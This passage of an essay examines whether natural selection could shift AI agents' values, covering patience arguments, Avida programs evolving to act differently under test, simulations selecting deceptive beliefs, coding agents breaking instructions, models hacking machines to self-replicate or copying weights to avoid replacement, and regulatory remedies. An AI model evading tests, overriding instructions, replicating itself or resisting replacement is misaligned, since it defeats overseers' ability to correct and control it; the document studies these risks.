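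### Expanding first and enjoying the results later

Even if agents solve these problems and hold their values fixed with little effort, selection might still favour lineages that care only about expansion. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman (2012) argues that it would favour them only slightly. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

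In Hanson's model of the colonisation frontier, a lineage that diverts resources to comfort falls behind. Shulman's Eudaimonians largely avoid this by waiting to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies available. Until then, they expand at nearly full speed, and their probes only have to carry the instruction to create those lives later. Shulman guesses that this instruction would add perhaps a billionth to the data on board and slow the journey by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the effect of chance differences in the distances between stars.

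Even so small a handicap would decide the outcome if colonists could keep spreading for ever, because the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a few billion light years are already out of reach, so selection has only a limited time to act.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, generalised the argument the following year. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013) he points out that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want the resources for. On this view, natural selection favours patience over any particular aim. He thinks animals rarely show such patience because they follow short-sighted drives instead of working backwards from a distant aim. People's children also share their values only loosely, and a growing foundation has to hire staff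 whose values gradually replace its founder's. Machines that plan ahead and copy their values exactly would have neither problem.

### An example with two aims

Two lineages of agents each start with 100 units of resources. One ultimately wants to fill its territory with happy people, and the other with copies of itself. Both reinvest everything, and their resources grow by 10 per cent per generation. After 100 generations, each has about 1.38 million units. Selection has favoured neither, because their different aims have not yet made them act differently.

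A third lineage could also want happy people but start creating them immediately, using 5 per cent of its resources per generation.

| Lineage | Resources after 100 generations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happy people, later | 1,378,000 | just under 50% |
| Copies of itself, later | 1,378,000 | just under 50% |
| Happy people, from the start | 8,200 | 0.3% |

By this time, the third lineage has spent about 9,900 units on happy people. Its patient counterpart has spent nothing and can now spend about 140 times that amount. Selection has nearly eliminated one of the two lineages that value happiness, but it did so because that lineage spent early.

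The example does not specify when the patient lineages should stop saving. In Shulman's case, the limits of the reachable universe determine this, since burning the last colonies for speed would gain nothing. An economy on Earth has no such stopping point. If one patient lineage began to spend 5 per cent of its resources per generation while the other went on saving, its share would fall from half to about 1 per cent in 90 generations. It would still be growing, and could live well if its property were safe. Its safety would depend partly on whether defence is easier than attack. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's talk about whether goodness can compete estimates a perhaps 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space.

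### Doubts about patience

In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that patient altruists might survive but expects them to remain a minority. Companies and states also plan strategically, and he sees no large advantage in looking a million years ahead instead of a few decades. A far-sighted altruist might try to shape advanced AI, for example, but rich egoists will invest in the same companies. Egoists who expect to live for billions of years will be just as patient as altruists. Tomasik also suspects that much of today's altruism comes from emotions that competition would eliminate. Christiano's argument therefore gives more reason to think that kindness could survive than that it would prevail.

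Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, adds fanatics, who care intensely about the future but want something terrible. In his illustration, people with good long-term values start at 1 per cent of the population and fanatics at 0.2 per cent. The first group spreads at a rate of 1.5, fanatics at 1.8 and everyone else at 1. The share of people with good values rises to just over 20 per cent, then declines as the fanatics take over. Crawford chose these rates to show that the outcome is possible, and admits that a lasting advantage for fanatics is implausible. But he argues that good values might be a handicap, because people who worry about irreversible mistakes hesitate before drastic action, while fanatics may seize power without scruple.

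Carlsmith examines the assumption behind this dispute, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy their rivals' strategies. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can gather resources in the same way, and differ only in what it finally builds.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption could fail in several ways. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or the winning strategy may itself cause suffering. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Agents that don't mind whether their successors share their values also don't have to use resources to guard against drift. Locusts pose a different problem because they don't want to keep anything. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. That would make no sense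 to an agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips. Rivals who both regret such waste could agree to stop it, but locusts have no reason to agree.

Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources wherever doing so increased the total they could eventually use. This answers much of the objection as long as plenty of unclaimed galaxies remain. It is weaker near the end, when the Eudaimonians would lose more by burning a galaxy than they could gain. A reader of Shulman's post notes that the plan requires great foresight and self-control. Another reply to the post is that patience may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

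### What would separate values from competitive success

An agent's values would not affect how well it competes if agents could pursue any aim with equal skill, plan far ahead and pass their aims on to better successors without any disadvantage. Even if such agents are possible, some may be less likely to multiply than others, because some aims may be harder to pass on. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stabilise without much effort if people lived indefinitely, could easily align AI with any goal, and had no major new technologies left to invent. AI systems would also have to be equally good at gaining resources and power whatever their final goals.

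Trying to keep values fixed would put agents at a disadvantage, so their values would still affect how well they compete. A lineage that tries to prevent change may avoid new experiences or send out fewer copies, as a state might hesitate to found colonies that could break away. Human history gives some reason to expect this to matter, since the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to keep their members' beliefs unchanged. Unlike people, AI systems can inspect and restore one another, but they can also alter their own minds far more radically than people can.

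A single world power would remove competition between states, though perhaps not between its own departments. Its values might also drift because it had no competitors. One reader of Christiano's essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* argues that modern habits of reasoning spread largely because societies needed them to compete, and that without that pressure these habits might decay or change at random. Tomasik expects a lot of drift before anyone achieves lasting control over goals, perhaps so much that the values eventually fixed would seem alien to people today.

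### How a population can change when its members do not

Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, concedes that designers might protect an AI system's values by storing them redundantly in a small, separate module. He still expects values to drift as competition shifts influence from some systems to others. Selection can change the average values of a population even when each system's values are copied perfectly, because perfect copying removes only the second term of the Price equation, which measures changes during transmission. The spread of locked-in bad values that Dafoe warns about would be an example of such selection.

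Selection can shift a population of lineages with fixed values only if their values differed when they became fixed and the difference affects growth. It affects growth if some lineages spend earlier, refuse methods that others use, protect vulnerable people or use more resources to keep their successors faithful, but not if agents with different aims save equally and use the same methods. The growth advantage must also last. An advantage of 0.01 in log growth per generation would take a lineage from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations, or two and a half years at one generation a day. If the advantage were a trillionth, as in Shulman's estimate for space travel, this would take more than nine trillion generations.

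Luck can shift the population even without any such advantage. In a later argument about the ownership of AI, Christiano suggested that investors whose machines share their values could keep a constant share of influence. Tomasik objects that investments succeed unequally, and that wars and political upheavals redistribute wealth. Christiano grants that the share would stay constant only on average. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and have the same expected log growth, but their actual log growth varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 per generation. After 100 generations, there is about a one in three chance that one is at least 17 times as large as the other.

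Exact copying limits how far selection can go. If 1,000 lineages fix their values permanently, selection can at most spread the fittest of them, whereas mutation would keep supplying fitter variants. But exact copying also prevents lost values from returning by accident. If the last lineage that cared about people died out, someone would have to restore it from a stored copy or design it again.

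## What do simulations and present AI systems show?

Self-copying programs have evolved inside computers since 1990, often in ways their designers never planned. Evidence about present AI agents is more scattered. Simulations show how tests can select for beliefs that only look good. Coding agents abandon their instructions partway through a job, and some language models can copy themselves to other machines when told to. Only part of this is natural selection, and none of these studies showed selection changing the values of agents in use.

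### Digital organisms

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer that he seeded with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. All later programs evolved from that one, as its copies contained occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Shorter programs copied themselves faster, and soon a parasite of only 45 instructions spread, which had no copying code and ran its neighbours' code instead. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by programs that used the parasites' processor time to reproduce themselves.

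Avida, which researchers at the California Institute of Technology began in 1993, gives experimenters more control. They can grant a program extra processor time when it performs a chosen calculation. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, once tried to stop a population from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutant arose, the system tested it in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off for a time and then rose again, because the surviving programs had evolved to behave differently when tested. They passed the test but replicated quickly outside it.

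This was the result of natural selection and required no intention to deceive. A mutant that happened to slow down only under test escaped removal, and its descendants inherited the trait. Lo and Zhao's model of penalties predicts the same kind of evasion. Avida's organisms are short programs with no goals, so the experiment is little evidence of what selection would do to an agent's goals. It does show that a limit on replication becomes part of the environment, and that a population may evolve to pass the test used to enforce the limit without obeying the limit itself.

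### Beliefs that pass the test

Ofria's check measured speed, which is easy to define, whereas AI developers can test for good behaviour only indirectly. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* examines how relying on indirect tests affects a population of models over many generations.

Each model in the simulation is a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers attached. Its alignment signal is how good it looks to evaluators, and its true value is how much good or harm it does in the world. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value. Every test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of the beliefs activated. The chance of becoming a parent then rises with the score:

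chance of reproducing ∝ e^(β × score)

Here β is the selection pressure, or how much developers care about the test. If two models' scores differ by 0.2, the better one has 1.2 times as many offspring at β = 1 and about 20 times as many at β = 15. True value has no effect on reproduction except through its correlation with the signal, which the simulation calls ρ. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

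deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25 per cent when signal and value are unrelated, and still 10 per cent at a correlation of 0.8.

In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies. With no correlation, the deceptive share rose from 25 to about 35 per cent, and with a perfect correlation it fell to zero. Between these extremes, mean true value ranged from about zero to 0.40, but mean test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43. An evaluator who saw only the scores could not have distinguished a population with a mean true value near zero from one with a mean of 0.40. Stronger selection pressure made populations settle sooner but barely changed the outcome, because selection could act only on the models present at the start.

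A second version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs look equally good to evaluators, while neutral ones look mediocre. Selection therefore removes the neutral beliefs without favouring either of the other two clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Part of that increase may come from how deceptive beliefs are counted, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also have a positive signal and a negative value, and so count as deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 50 per cent of the initial beliefs, the final share was only slightly higher than that, at 55 per cent.

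Mutation changes the effect of selection pressure. A mutation swaps one of a model's beliefs for another from the whole pool, as fine-tuning or new training data might. At β = 15, the mean score reached 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it, because mutation let each generation find beliefs that looked better than the last generation's. True value fell slightly, from −0.058 at the lowest pressure to −0.083 at the highest, so stronger selection raised scores without improving what they were meant to measure.

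The last set of simulations compares remedies with a baseline that has unchanging tests and no mutation.

| Change | Effect on test score | Effect on true value |
|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Evaluators who grow better at recognising true value | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both of these, plus mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

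Better evaluators alone reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered scores, which would make the resulting models harder to sell. Combining all three changes reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores, probably because mutation supplied beliefs that were good and also looked good, which the improved tests could then select. The simulations did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are needed. They also model better evaluators simply by raising the correlation between signal and value over time, which in practice is most of the work of alignment research.

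These simulations select on test scores, and true value changes through its correlation with those scores and by chance. They treat beliefs as independent, with effects that add up, whereas a real model's dispositions interact. This is a breeder scenario, because people's tests decide which agents reproduce.

### Selection without an evaluator

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulates selection without an evaluator, a goal or a reward. For a limited lifetime, a controller with at most 20 adjustable parameters steers a simulated body around a dish that contains food. When the controller expires, a mutated copy of a controller chosen at random from those still alive takes over the body. Controllers age twenty times more slowly near the food, so those that stay there have more chances to be copied.

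In the first of three worlds, a crude guidance signal already pushed the body towards the food, and the controllers could have improved on it by using their sensors. Instead, they evolved a constant backward push that ignored the sensors and exploited the simulated physics to hold the body just inside the feeding zone. Shkolnikov's hand-written steering program did better, so selection had produced a strategy that was easy to reach rather than the best one. In the second world, the guidance was out of date, and the best possible constant push would have kept the body near food only 40.5 per cent of the time. The controllers there evolved to use their sensors, and their time near food rose from 3 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent in the three runs.

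Then Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor. Populations he had stopped from mutating steered away from the food and spent under 1 per cent of their time near it. Populations that kept evolving recovered in all three runs. This shows why competing agents may not want to make too much of themselves unchangeable, though an agent could in principle update how it reads a sensor without changing its values.

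In the experiment, selection produced unplanned behaviour within 100 controller lifetimes, but this wasn't a change of values, which such small controllers hardly have. Shkolnikov infers that selection could disfavour agents that respect a constraint wherever breaking it helps agents persist, but lists this "alignment erosion" as a risk that the mechanism implies but that has not been directly tested.

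### Drift within one job

Language models can depart from their instructions even when they are not being copied. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave 12 programming tasks in random order to three coding agents, which ran on GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. A standing instruction told the agents which value to favour in a conflict between usefulness of data and privacy, convenience and security, or efficiency and security. In half of the conditions, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. These comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about an official investigation. Each agent went through every condition ten times.

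GPT-5 mini drifted most clearly when told to put efficiency before security. When comments argued for security, it followed the instruction in every run at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When told to put data quality before privacy, it nearly always broke the instruction if comments argued for privacy, and never did without them. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted little when told to protect privacy or security instead. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents readily abandon instructions that conflict with values they hold strongly. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, since comments about lost accuracy led it to export personal records without anonymising them, against its instructions.

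Because the tasks came in random order, harder tasks at the end can't explain why violations increased. The build-up of comments and earlier work is a more likely cause, although Saebo and colleagues did little to separate possible causes. Some violations in the runs without comments may have been mistakes. A second model, asked to look for deliberate violations, found none in the convenience runs where the first check had counted some violations. The codebase was small, the choices were artificially limited to two options, and every pair involved a value related to safety.

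None of this is evolution, because no agent left more copies than another and the models' parameters didn't change over the twelve tasks. A new session would start with the original behaviour. It's even doubtful that the agents' values changed at all. The asymmetry suggests that values from training gradually overrode an instruction, so "instability" is a better term for this than "value drift".

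Such changes would become Lamarckian evolution if successors inherited them, for example by reading a memory file from earlier sessions or by being trained on the transcripts. An owner who wanted efficient code might also drop agents that kept adding security checks, and so select against a value most people would want to keep.

Conflict between agents is also easy to mistake for natural selection. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic ran three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite a shared program in a different language. The copies attacked one another with self-replicating malware. Shulman's superorganisms depend on the assumption that copies will naturally act as one, and this result counts against it because conflicting instructions were enough to divide agents with identical parameters.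 But the contest could not have changed the population's inherited traits, because the winner's parameters would have been the same as the losers'.

### Agents that build their successors

Some artificial agents do pass their changes on. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, keeps an archive of variants and picks new parents from it, mostly those with high scores. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a standard test of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so only the tools and working procedures around it evolved. Shkolnikov cites several systems of this type and notes that which changes survive depends on an externally supplied score. These systems undergo selection, but people choose the test and can stop the process.

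AI companies now have something similar on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware reported earlier in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and Anthropic's securities filing in October put the figure for September above 90 per cent. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the next step, in which each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement.

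Anthropic also cautioned that the occasional misalignment of current models might become more common and harder to understand as these models build their successors. If each model passed on a slightly distorted version of its values, the distortions could accumulate along a single lineage, causing value drift through redesign without any competition between variants. Anthropic's caution is a forecast. Measuring the effect would require comparing the values of several successive models, each built mainly by the one before, but Anthropic's staff still supervise the building and decide which model to release.

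### How well can agents copy themselves?

An ecosystem scenario needs agents that can multiply without human help. In 2025 an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) copied itself in 70 per cent of trials when researchers gave it direct access to the destination. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which an agent had to break into a deliberately weak test machine and leave a working copy of a model there. Success rates rose steeply from one model release to the next.

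| Model | Released | Runs that left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own parameters, which their makers keep on company servers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. This was not reproduction in the evolutionary sense, because the installed model inherited nothing from the model that installed it. The Qwen models did copy themselves, with success rates of up to 33 per cent. In one demonstration, a Qwen model started a chain of three successive copies on machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Air and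 colleagues then ended the experiment.

Agents can produce a chain of copies without producing a growing population. In a separate series of tests, the success rate was 19 per cent for the original model, 9 per cent for its copy and 6 per cent for the copy's copy, though each faced a different target. At 6 per cent, an agent needs about 17 attempts per success, so a population would grow only if the average copy made more than about 17 attempts before someone shut it down. Each test machine had a single easy weakness and no defences. The agents were also told to replicate, so the tests measured their ability to do so but not their inclination.

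The copies had the same parameters as the original, so there were no inherited differences for selection to act on. If copies did vary, refusal to replicate might be one of the first traits to disappear. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and a smaller, newer one refused in 11 of 59. If both kinds were spreading without human control, a model that refused to copy itself would leave no descendants, and readiness to replicate would become more common even if nobody had trained for it.

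As AI systems got better at replicating autonomously, companies gave this ability less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger one of its higher levels of protection, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

### Anthropic's warning

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) think much smaller models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices. They expect these models to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to stop because there would be no central place to switch them off. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one infected device would become about a thousand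 in a month.

Their tests covered separate parts of the process. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Only GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman calculate that small models will reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

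The gap between the two groups of models matters more than the success rates. GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it has 744 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, and was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server. Here too, parent and offspring were different models, since GLM-5.2 left the devices with a much smaller model from another family that could not have continued the process.

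Speed is another obstacle. Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 linked television boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that rate, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes. The researchers also left out a security step in the replication test. Saxton (2026) quotes them in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

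Outside experts disagreed about how much this mattered. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting technical paper. The computer scientist Zhengxiong Li was worried about the prospect of a worm that can improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to study, given recent cases of rogue AI activity, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin is right that the tests show no present emergency. But the success rates in the table rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, so a judgement of October's models may soon be out of date.

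The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that Anthropic suggested a realistic worst case would involve a swarm of different models replicating in different ways. The company also expects a future "awash with agents", some of them outside human control. The swarm scenario goes beyond the experiments, but it is the most important part of the warning for evolution because a mixed swarm, unlike a set of identical copies, could evolve.

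### Would they want to?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models lack the drives that would make artificial agents dangerous. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them internal signals of what helps or threatens their survival. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Language models produce output for others and take their goals from users' prompts. He argues that nothing in their history would have given them an urge to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

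This argument is about where drives come from and includes no measurements, and some behaviour already fits it poorly. In earlier work that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the language models tested tried to replicate when their work came under pressure and they had the means to do so. Other models sometimes tried to copy their parameters elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. The models may have learned this from human writing, or treated survival as a step towards an assigned task. Heylighen holds that models absorb human values from text, and humans commonly want to go on existing.

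His account of animals also implies that the reassurance might not last. If natural selection gave organisms their drives by eliminating individuals that failed to survive and reproduce, it could do the same to artificial agents once they had to keep themselves running. Agents in an ecosystem scenario could then start without such drives, as today's systems do, and acquire them later.

### What would count as observing it

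To observe selection on values, researchers would have to follow enough independent lineages to rule out genetic drift, count the copies each agent leaves, and test values directly in parents and offspring over many generations. To call the process unsupervised, they would also have to show that variants were not kept by human choice or according to benchmark scores.

None of the studies above observed sustained, unsupervised selection on the values of deployed agents, though each covers part of that process. Shkolnikov counted lineages over 100 lifetimes, but in controllers without values. Saebo and colleagues measured conflicts between values, but in agents that left no descendants. Air and colleagues followed descendants for three steps, but the descendants all had the same parameters.

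The version with human breeders would be easiest to study now. Public repositories already record many models' ancestry and download counts, so researchers could run the same tests of values on parent models and their fine-tuned descendants. They could check whether models with certain values leave more descendants, and whether values change from parent to child. To study the version without breeders, they could let varied agents replicate inside a sealed network. The Avida results are a reason to measure values, in either study, in situations that the agents cannot tell apart from ordinary work.

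## What would regulation have to control to stop the drift?

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, so a regulator could interrupt it at any of these points or limit copying directly. Existing proposals cover all four approaches. Rules on variation determine which agents anyone may make, and rules on inheritance determine what their successors may change. Rules on replication set how many copies may run and who permits them. Rules on fitness leave copying to agents and their owners but change which kinds of success lead to more copies.

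Limits on copying and changes to rewards act on selection, but they don't prevent an agent's values from shifting when it learns or when a developer retrains it. Learning and redesign can change agents much faster than selection does, so a regulator who wants to stop drift also has to control inheritance.

### Which agents may be made

Bostrom considers two ways to protect what he calls eudaemonic agents, which are conscious and still do some things as ends in themselves. Society could prevent other kinds of agent from arising, or change the fitness function, meaning the conditions that determine how many copies each kind leaves.

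Bostrom rejects prevention as the main strategy. Random copying errors would be easy to prevent, because designers could encrypt a replicator's control system so that almost any accidental change would destroy it. But new kinds of agent also arise when emulated minds combine modules from different sources, enhance an ability or adopt new ideas. Nobody could reliably predict the results, so prevention might require a static society that banned experiments and new forms of organisation. Bostrom considers such a society undesirable in itself.

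Even preventing every new mutation would come too late if the original population already contained agents whose copies would come to dominate. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would copy themselves as often as possible and give up leisure to do so. Their copies would eventually dominate without any mutations, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people. He would use prevention only where the harm is clear and the measure would take fairly few resources, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

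Hendrycks relies more on design. He proposes shaping agents' motives, limiting their actions, and setting up institutions that make them cooperate. To shape motives, he suggests that an agent simulate a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent follows the outcome. If utilitarian delegates wanted to replace humans with more efficient producers of pleasure, Kantian delegates might make them settle for improving human lives instead.

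Hendrycks suggests limiting agents' actions with an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks every action an agent considers and blocks the immoral ones. Unlike a test before release, it would keep working when nobody was monitoring the agent. Inspectors could also examine an agent's internal workings for harmful plans, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

An agent with a conscience turns down some profitable actions, so agents without one would outcompete it unless the law required all agents to have one. Hendrycks also expects evolution to work against any internal constraint. Selection might, for example, favour agents that sincerely believed their harmful plans were safe, and an honesty check would not expose them. He therefore wants several imperfect safeguards used in succession. If three independent safeguards each missed a tenth of harmful agents, only one harmful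 agent in 1,000 would get past all three. But that one would be the agent that left copies, so the safeguards would catch a smaller proportion of the next generation.

### What successors may change

Müller and colleagues propose treating model variants as genetic material, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. The Brighter Side of News reports that this would include tracing and reviewing adapters and merges. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour, and a merge combines the parameters of several models. Both let a trait move between lineages without anyone copying a whole agent, much as bacteria pass each other genes for antibiotic resistance.

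Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering each agent's parameters, standing instructions, memories, tools, deployment settings, and the models that score its behaviour during training. An agent can change considerably even when its parameters stay the same. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run.

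They also want every variant to carry a revocable signature. A signature could show where a variant came from and whether anyone had tampered with it, but not whether its values differed from its parent's. To find that out, a regulator would have to test both the variant and its parent.

Bostrom suggests that agents could supervise their own changes through "safety pacts". Before enhancing itself, an emulated mind would appoint a copy of itself as overseer. The copy could reverse the change within a set period if it judged that the change was for the worse. This protects an agent against changes it would regret, but it doesn't prevent changes that the agent wants and other people fear.

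He has a stricter rule for colonists in space, whom no government could easily follow. Every colonist would have a fundamental desire to obey certain basic laws, including one that required its offspring to have the same desire. As technology improved, colonists would have to verify their offspring more thoroughly, so that the probability of defection fell quickly towards zero. If one reproduction in 1,000 produced a defector, a line of descent would have only a 37 per cent chance of remaining loyal through 1,000 reproductions. If the probability started at one in 1,000 but halved with each reproduction, the line's chance of remaining loyal would never fall below 99.8 per cent.

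### How many copies, and who permits them

Müller and colleagues prioritise control of replication over their other proposals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, humans must keep "absolute and complete" centralised control of AI reproduction. A human would have to approve deployments and any attempt by an agent to host itself on another machine. Müller and colleagues also recommend licensing, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

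Regulators would first need to know which systems these rules should cover. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances on its own.
- Its instructions, memories, code or other changeable parts persist in a heritable form.
- It has ways to vary these parts, such as rewriting or merging them.
- Some pressure, such as market performance or the need to evade shutdown, favours certain variants.
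- It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

By this test, a highly capable chatbot that keeps no memories and cannot start copies of itself would pose less evolutionary risk than a mediocre agent with all five properties. Rana and Singh would set fixed conditions for release. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and they would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations.

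A limit on the total number of agents would not stop selection. Suppose a government allowed 1,000 agents and auctioned the permits. If lawbreaking agents earned more than law-abiding ones, their owners could outbid the rest, and the lawbreakers' share would rise as in an open market. A fixed quota for each lineage would stop this, but it would also keep better agents from replacing worse ones. If the government instead gave permits to agents that passed a test, it would be selecting the agents itself, and the result would depend on whether the test rewarded good behaviour or only the appearance of it.

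The government would also have to decide what to count. If it counted agents, an owner with a permit for one might run it ten times faster and get the work of ten. A limit on computing power would close this loophole, and inspectors can find data centres more easily than the files that store agents.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom give another reason to look at hardware. Manufacturers can keep building computers as long as their output pays for them, so a few digital minds could soon multiply until they vastly outnumber humans. If each has moral claims comparable to a person's, their collective claims grow with their numbers.

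Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* against simply applying current human norms to digital minds. The freedom to reproduce is an obvious norm to reconsider. If a country gave every copy a vote, a lineage that began with 1,000 copies and doubled every week would outnumber 50 million human voters after 16 weeks. The country could limit copying, or it could make the copies share one vote and one guaranteed income. Sharing would let agents multiply but remove the political reward for it.

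Hendrycks fears that giving AI systems rights early would take away people's ability to influence which agents multiply. He would withhold rights for several decades and avoid building systems that can suffer or deserve rights. This approach works only if developers can tell which systems can suffer. If they guessed wrong, withholding rights would deny protection to beings that needed it.

### What success earns

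Bostrom's preferred policy is to change the fitness function. Laws, institutions and attitudes already affect which agents thrive, so he sees nothing unnatural in adjusting them on purpose. He wants to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep those resources from falling to zero, even if other agents hold a growing share. He does not want to eliminate all other agents, because even a property-owning robot without feelings could benefit everyone if it increased total wealth.

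Bostrom would rather tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise eudaemonic minds than ban outsourcing. He thinks a ban would waste too much, because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. Under a tax, agents would still outsource where it brought the largest gains.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a lineage of outsourcers grows by 10 per cent per period and a eudaemonic lineage grows by 8 per cent. If they start at the same size, the outsourcers are about six times as numerous after 100 periods. A tax on the outsourcers makes the two grow equally fast when

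1.10 × (1 − tax rate) = 1.08

The tax rate is about 1.8 per cent of the outsourcers' stock at the end of each period. If both lineages start with 100 units, the outsourcers grow to 110 and the eudaemonic lineage grows to 108, so the government takes 2 units from the outsourcers to leave them equal. If the government gives the revenue to the eudaemonic lineage, it needs to take only 1 unit while the two are the same size, and both end the period with 109.

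The tax is small, but the government has to keep adjusting it. If the outsourcers found a way to grow by 11 per cent, the old rate would leave them almost 1 per cent ahead each period, and they would outnumber the other lineage by 99 to one after about 508 periods. Officials would also have to recognise which agents were eudaemonic. If an agent could qualify for the subsidy by staging a few concerts, selection would favour agents that staged them only to collect the subsidy.

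Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value eudaemonic lives can pay for them without government help. First, powerful competitors might rob eudaemonic agents or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Second, some eudaemonic agents might change their preferences or have offspring with different ones, and their numbers would dwindle unless as many agents changed in the other direction. Third, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. Even if a million people want it to continue, each can leave the others to pay for it, so it may disappear even though they would all have been better off if everyone had contributed.

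Hendrycks's cooperative institutions would also change which behavior succeeds. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and humans that would restrain any system that tried to dominate the rest, as human groups have long restrained bullies. Aggression would no longer help an agent spread, because the others would unite against it. But the coalition fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and it becomes dangerous if its AI members collude against humans. Hendrycks also recommends that countries and companies cooperate to remove the pressure to compete, and that regulation follow the model of aviation, where American authorities approve new aircraft before they enter service.

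Müller and colleagues would use routine testing to put deceptive agents at a disadvantage. Their aim is close to Bostrom's, but testers would have to detect behaviour that agents have a reason to hide, whereas a tax on outsourcing could at least start from purchases.

### Why partial coverage leaks

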